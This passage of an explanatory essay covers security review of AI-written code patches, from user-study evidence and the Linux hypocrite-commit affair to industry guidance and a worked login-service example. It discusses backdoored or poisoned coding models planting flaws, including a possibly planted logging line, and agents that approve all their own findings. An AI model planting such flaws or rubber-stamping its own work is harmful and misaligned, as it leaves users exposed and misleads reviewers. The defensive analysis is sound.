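The people with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, yet on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. In the folder task, the assistant often wrote code that checked only whether a path began with the folder's name, much like the faulty plexus-utils fix of 2016. One participant asked it for code that would not open files outside the folder, received this kind of check and submitted it.

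The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each one accounts for seven percentage points. When the researchers controlled for experience and corrected for multiple comparisons, the assistant's effect was not statistically significant on any single task, and across all tasks it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056). The share of the comparison group that wrote code open to SQL injection is 7% in the paper's text but adds up to 21% in its table. At 21%, the difference from the assistant group's 36% would not be significant. An earlier experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, which used only C, found just 10% more security bugs with an assistant, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

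About 85% of the Stanford participants were students, and Codex is long obsolete, so the finding about confidence is probably more likely to still hold than the exact rates. In the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. Participants had substantially edited 87% of the secure answers. These figures don't prove that distrust produces better code, because people who know more about security may both trust the assistant less and edit more.

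Professionals had similar trouble in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), a more recent study in which 44 developers completed security tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. Although the researchers had told them that security would count, only a few thought about it explicitly while using Copilot, and many did not realize that their finished code was insecure.

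The assistant therefore may not make a professional's code less secure, but professionals can't be relied on to catch security flaws in the assistant's code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied developers with different amounts of coding experience from before AI tools and found that they now think about security mainly when reviewing code and less while writing it, so a careless review does more harm. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers trusted AI output too much and skipped critical review.

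One remedy is to state the security requirements before the model writes anything. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) assumes that users who don't supply them get whatever the model does by default. Written requirements also give the reviewer something specific to check.

### Deliberately flawed Linux patches

All of those studies concerned accidental flaws. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether people would catch deliberate ones. They used false identities to send the Linux kernel's maintainers "hypocrite commits", small patches that appeared to fix something but were meant to introduce a vulnerability.

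Accounts differ slightly on how many they sent. The kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021) reproduces a list of five messages, the first dated August 4. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, sent from August 9 onward, and treats earlier ones as good-faith work. It says one of the four was valid and only three contained real bugs. The maintainers accepted none of those three, but not always because they had noticed the bug, according to an LWN article quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

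The experiment's three rejections are too few to show whether kernel review is reliable or easy to fool. Even if reviewers accepted 63% of such patches, they would reject three in a row about 5% of the time.

The bigger dispute was about ethics. In an open letter, covered in Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*, the researchers admitted using the maintainers' effort without permission. In the discussion below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the academics who had first complained argued that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm, and that a research group is not entitled to decide for itself whether such an experiment is ethical. Another reader thought it absurd to compare a bad patch with a medical experiment, and pointed out that companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. But employees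 have usually accepted such tests as a condition of their work, and the maintainers had not agreed to take part. The researchers withdrew their paper and the university apologized.

In April 2021 the same group submitted a new batch of poor patches, which led Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, to ban the university's contributions. Machek objected that kernel developers had publicly called the university's patches bad-faith submissions even though there was no deception in 2021, and asked whether those developers owed an apology too.

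After losing trust in one contributor, the Linux kernel's developers had to review 435 past contributions again, and 85 people helped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. They eventually removed 37 patches, Slashdot's *Linux 5.13 Reverts and Fixes Problematic University of Minnesota Patches* reports, mostly because of quality problems in work sent in good faith. An organization that discovers a backdoor in its coding model would face the same task, probably with far more patches. It could find them quickly if it had recorded which model wrote each one.

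In the closest test with a poisoned model, a small one by Yan's team, nine of ten programmers accepted at least one planted flaw. They were building an application rather than reviewing a patch, so a dedicated reviewer might do better.

### When review costs as much as writing

Wheeler quotes the 1Password study's argument that a reviewer who understands the code well enough to judge a patch for a complex vulnerability could usually have written a correct one. The reviewer also spends time rejecting bad patches.

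Whether AI saves time depends on how many of the patches are right. Suppose a person takes *w* hours to write a correct patch and *r* hours to judge an AI-written one, and a share *s* of the AI's patches is correct. A reviewer who keeps going until a correct patch appears will read 1/*s* patches on average, so AI saves time only if

*r*/*s* < *w*.

A patch might take four hours to write by hand and two to review. If 26% of the AI's patches are correct, which is 1Password's pessimistic and disputed figure, finding a correct one takes about 7.7 hours of review on average. If 80% are correct, it takes 2.5 hours. Team Atlanta found roughly that rate among patches from its best setup that had passed automatic checks. Running the tests before anyone reads the patches can therefore make reviewing AI patches faster than writing one by hand.

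The formula is a little too pessimistic, since reading one wrong patch makes the next one quicker to judge, but also too optimistic, since it assumes that the reviewer never approves a bad patch. The argument from 1Password is weak for small repairs, where *r* may be a few minutes. Mierczuk and colleagues want engineers who know the code to oversee AI patches, and they do not recommend giving up on such patches.

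Urgency makes good review harder because reviewers are likely to have the least time to understand patches for severe, recent flaws. Keith Hoodlet, who co-wrote the study, says in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that the team chose such flaws because defenders want to fix them quickly and may turn to a model for help.

Filtering also helps with vulnerability reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate a report, so even these 99 would take between 99 and 792 hours.

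### What the guides ask for

The most practical guide is *Finding and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities Using AI*, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in October 2026. It covers the steps from preparing a threat model to deploying the fix. In its announcement, OpenSSF (2026) warns developers never to trust AI patches blindly, and asks for automated tests and review by another person before anyone merges a patch. AI should run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can access, with a person approving risky actions and a way to stop it immediately.

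The guide also recommends separating finding flaws from validating them, because an agent that does both often dismisses real vulnerabilities. Cloudflare separated the two jobs because its agents did the opposite and approved all their own findings. Separate OpenSSF (2026) advice on writing code with AI recommends working in small steps, with a person reviewing each one and saving it so that it is easy to undo. Small steps also make review easier because each change has fewer lines to understand.

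CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) asks people who report flaws to someone else's project to supply a tested example fix and a working proof of concept that demonstrates a vulnerability and not just a bug. If the model refuses to write the proof of concept, the reporter has to write it. This moves much of the work from the maintainers to the people who chose to run the scan.

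The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile in 2024, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, that extends its general advice on secure development to companies that build, adapt or buy AI models. NIST recommends that they examine training data for signs of poisoning and track where the data came from. The profile has no separate procedure for AI-written code because NIST holds that developers should check all code for vulnerabilities before using it.

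OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a list of ten risks for applications that use language models. The 2025 edition has separate entries for data and model poisoning and for misinformation, which includes insecure code that users rely on too readily. Another entry, excessive agency, covers models with more permissions than they need. OWASP recommends requiring a person's approval for actions that could do serious damage.

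NIST and OWASP address tampering more directly than OpenSSF does, but mostly through the model's data, suppliers and permissions. OpenSSF explains in more detail how to check a patch, but the reasons it gives are about ordinary mistakes. An organization that suspects its model is compromised needs to combine these approaches and have a person or an unrelated model do OpenSSF's separate validation step.

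### Project rules and the law

Kubernetes and the Linux kernel both accept AI-assisted code, but their rules differ. Kubernetes contributors have to disclose that they used AI and be able to explain the changes themselves. For the kernel, only a person can certify the right to submit the code, and that person takes responsibility for reviewing it. The kernel project also asks contributors to name the tool and model version they used, which would make it much easier to find a poisoned model's patches later.

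Other projects have refused AI-written code. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. QEMU, which simulates computer hardware, adopted a ban in 2025 because the legal status of the code was unclear. Neither ban was mainly a response to poisoned models. Projects can't fully enforce such bans, because no one can recognize AI-written code with certainty.

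The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold commercially in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The 24-hour limit applies only to the warning, so it doesn't justify releasing a patch without review.

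Most of the Act's other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test them regularly, and take due care with components made by others. The highest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations that support commercially used projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

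Aniszczyk and colleagues expect that companies under these deadlines will sometimes repair their own copies of open-source projects instead of waiting for the maintainers. If so, people who know the code less well will review more of the AI-written patches.

| Text | Who has to follow it | Does it address a tampered model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF's guide | Nobody; it is advice | Its main points concern mistakes, though a sandbox also limits a tampered model |
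| NIST's profile | Nobody, unless a customer or agency requires it | Yes, through training data and provenance |
| OWASP's list | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Yes, as a separate risk |
| Project rules | Anyone contributing to that project | Not directly, but records of the model used would help later |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers selling in the EU, with lighter duties for some foundations | Not specifically; the manufacturer is responsible for the product whoever wrote the code |

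### One patch for a login service

An invented example shows how these checks fit together. A company's login service emails password-reset links. An AI agent reports that each link keeps working after its first use, so someone who finds an old email could take over the account.

An engineer first reads the agent's proof of concept, then runs it against the unchanged code on an isolated machine. The test resets a test account's password, then tries the same link again, and the second reset also succeeds. This shows that the code accepts a used link, provided that the engineer has understood the test and the machine is sound.

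A person then has to decide what the service should do. In its instructions for fixing findings with its coding agent Codex, OpenAI says the agent should ask before guessing a product policy or an intended security rule. Here the service's owner writes down that a link works once, expires after 30 minutes, and stops working when the user requests a newer one. The model could not have learned the last two requirements from the bug report. The owner also judges the flaw serious because it can expose any customer's account.

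OpenAI's instructions next call for the smallest safe change. The model's first patch checks whether the database has marked the link as used, changes the password, and then marks the link. The proof of concept now fails, but this shows only that one attack no longer works. Another engineer, using a fuzzer and a model from an unrelated family, sends two requests at once, and both succeed because each checks the link before the other has marked it. The model's second patch checks and marks the link in a single database operation. This attack now fails too, but the team still has to trust that it has tried the attacks that matter.

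The build system, which the agent cannot alter, runs the company's own tests. The agent has added a regression test, which would reveal the flaw if it came back, and the engineer confirms that it fails on the old code and passes on the new. One of the company's tests then fails because the service uses up the link even when it rejects a user's new password as too short. Some companies would accept this inconvenience, but the owner decides against it, and the model moves the password check earlier. Passing the tests shows that the cases in them work, but the team has to trust that the tests include the important cases.

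The engineer who maintains the login service now asks the reason for every changed line. One new line copies each reset link into the server's log. The tests pass without it, and because the service logs the link before it is used, anyone who could read the log might get into the account first. The line may be left over from debugging, or an attacker may have planted it. The engineer deletes it without needing to know which, then searches the model's earlier patches for similar lines. A second engineer reviews the patch without first reading the model's explanation, to avoid adopting its assumptions. At this point the company relies mainly on the two engineers' knowledge and attention.

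After both engineers approve, the company builds the program from the reviewed source code and signs it. The signature lets its servers confirm that they have received that build, but the company still has to trust the compiler and the build system. The owner approves a release to 1% of users. If ordinary resets start failing, the team will probably see it within hours and can go back to the old version. A first day without problems is only weak evidence that the patch has no hidden flaws. The team keeps all the new tests and records which model wrote the patch.

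### Matching the effort to the harm

Few patches justify that much work. Suppose the probability that a patch still contains a serious flaw is *p*, another check would catch a share *d* of such flaws, and one that got through would cost *H*. The check is then worth about

*p* × *d* × *H*.

If 5% of patches still contain a serious flaw and a second reviewer would catch 40% of those flaws, reviewing a patch is worth $40,000 for a login service where a flaw would cost $2 million. For an internal tool where a flaw would cost $5,000, the review is worth $100, which is probably less than the reviewer's time costs. The internal tool might need only automatic tests and one quick reading, as long as it has no access to more important systems.

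These values of *p* and *d* are only guesses, and tampering makes them less reliable. An attacker would aim a backdoor at code where a flaw does the most damage, so the probability may be higher for the login service than the model's general record suggests. A long run of good patches to minor tools doesn't justify reviewing the login service less carefully.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the company can switch off password resets by email for a day and have support staff handle resets instead. That costs money and annoys customers, but it gives engineers time to review the patch properly.
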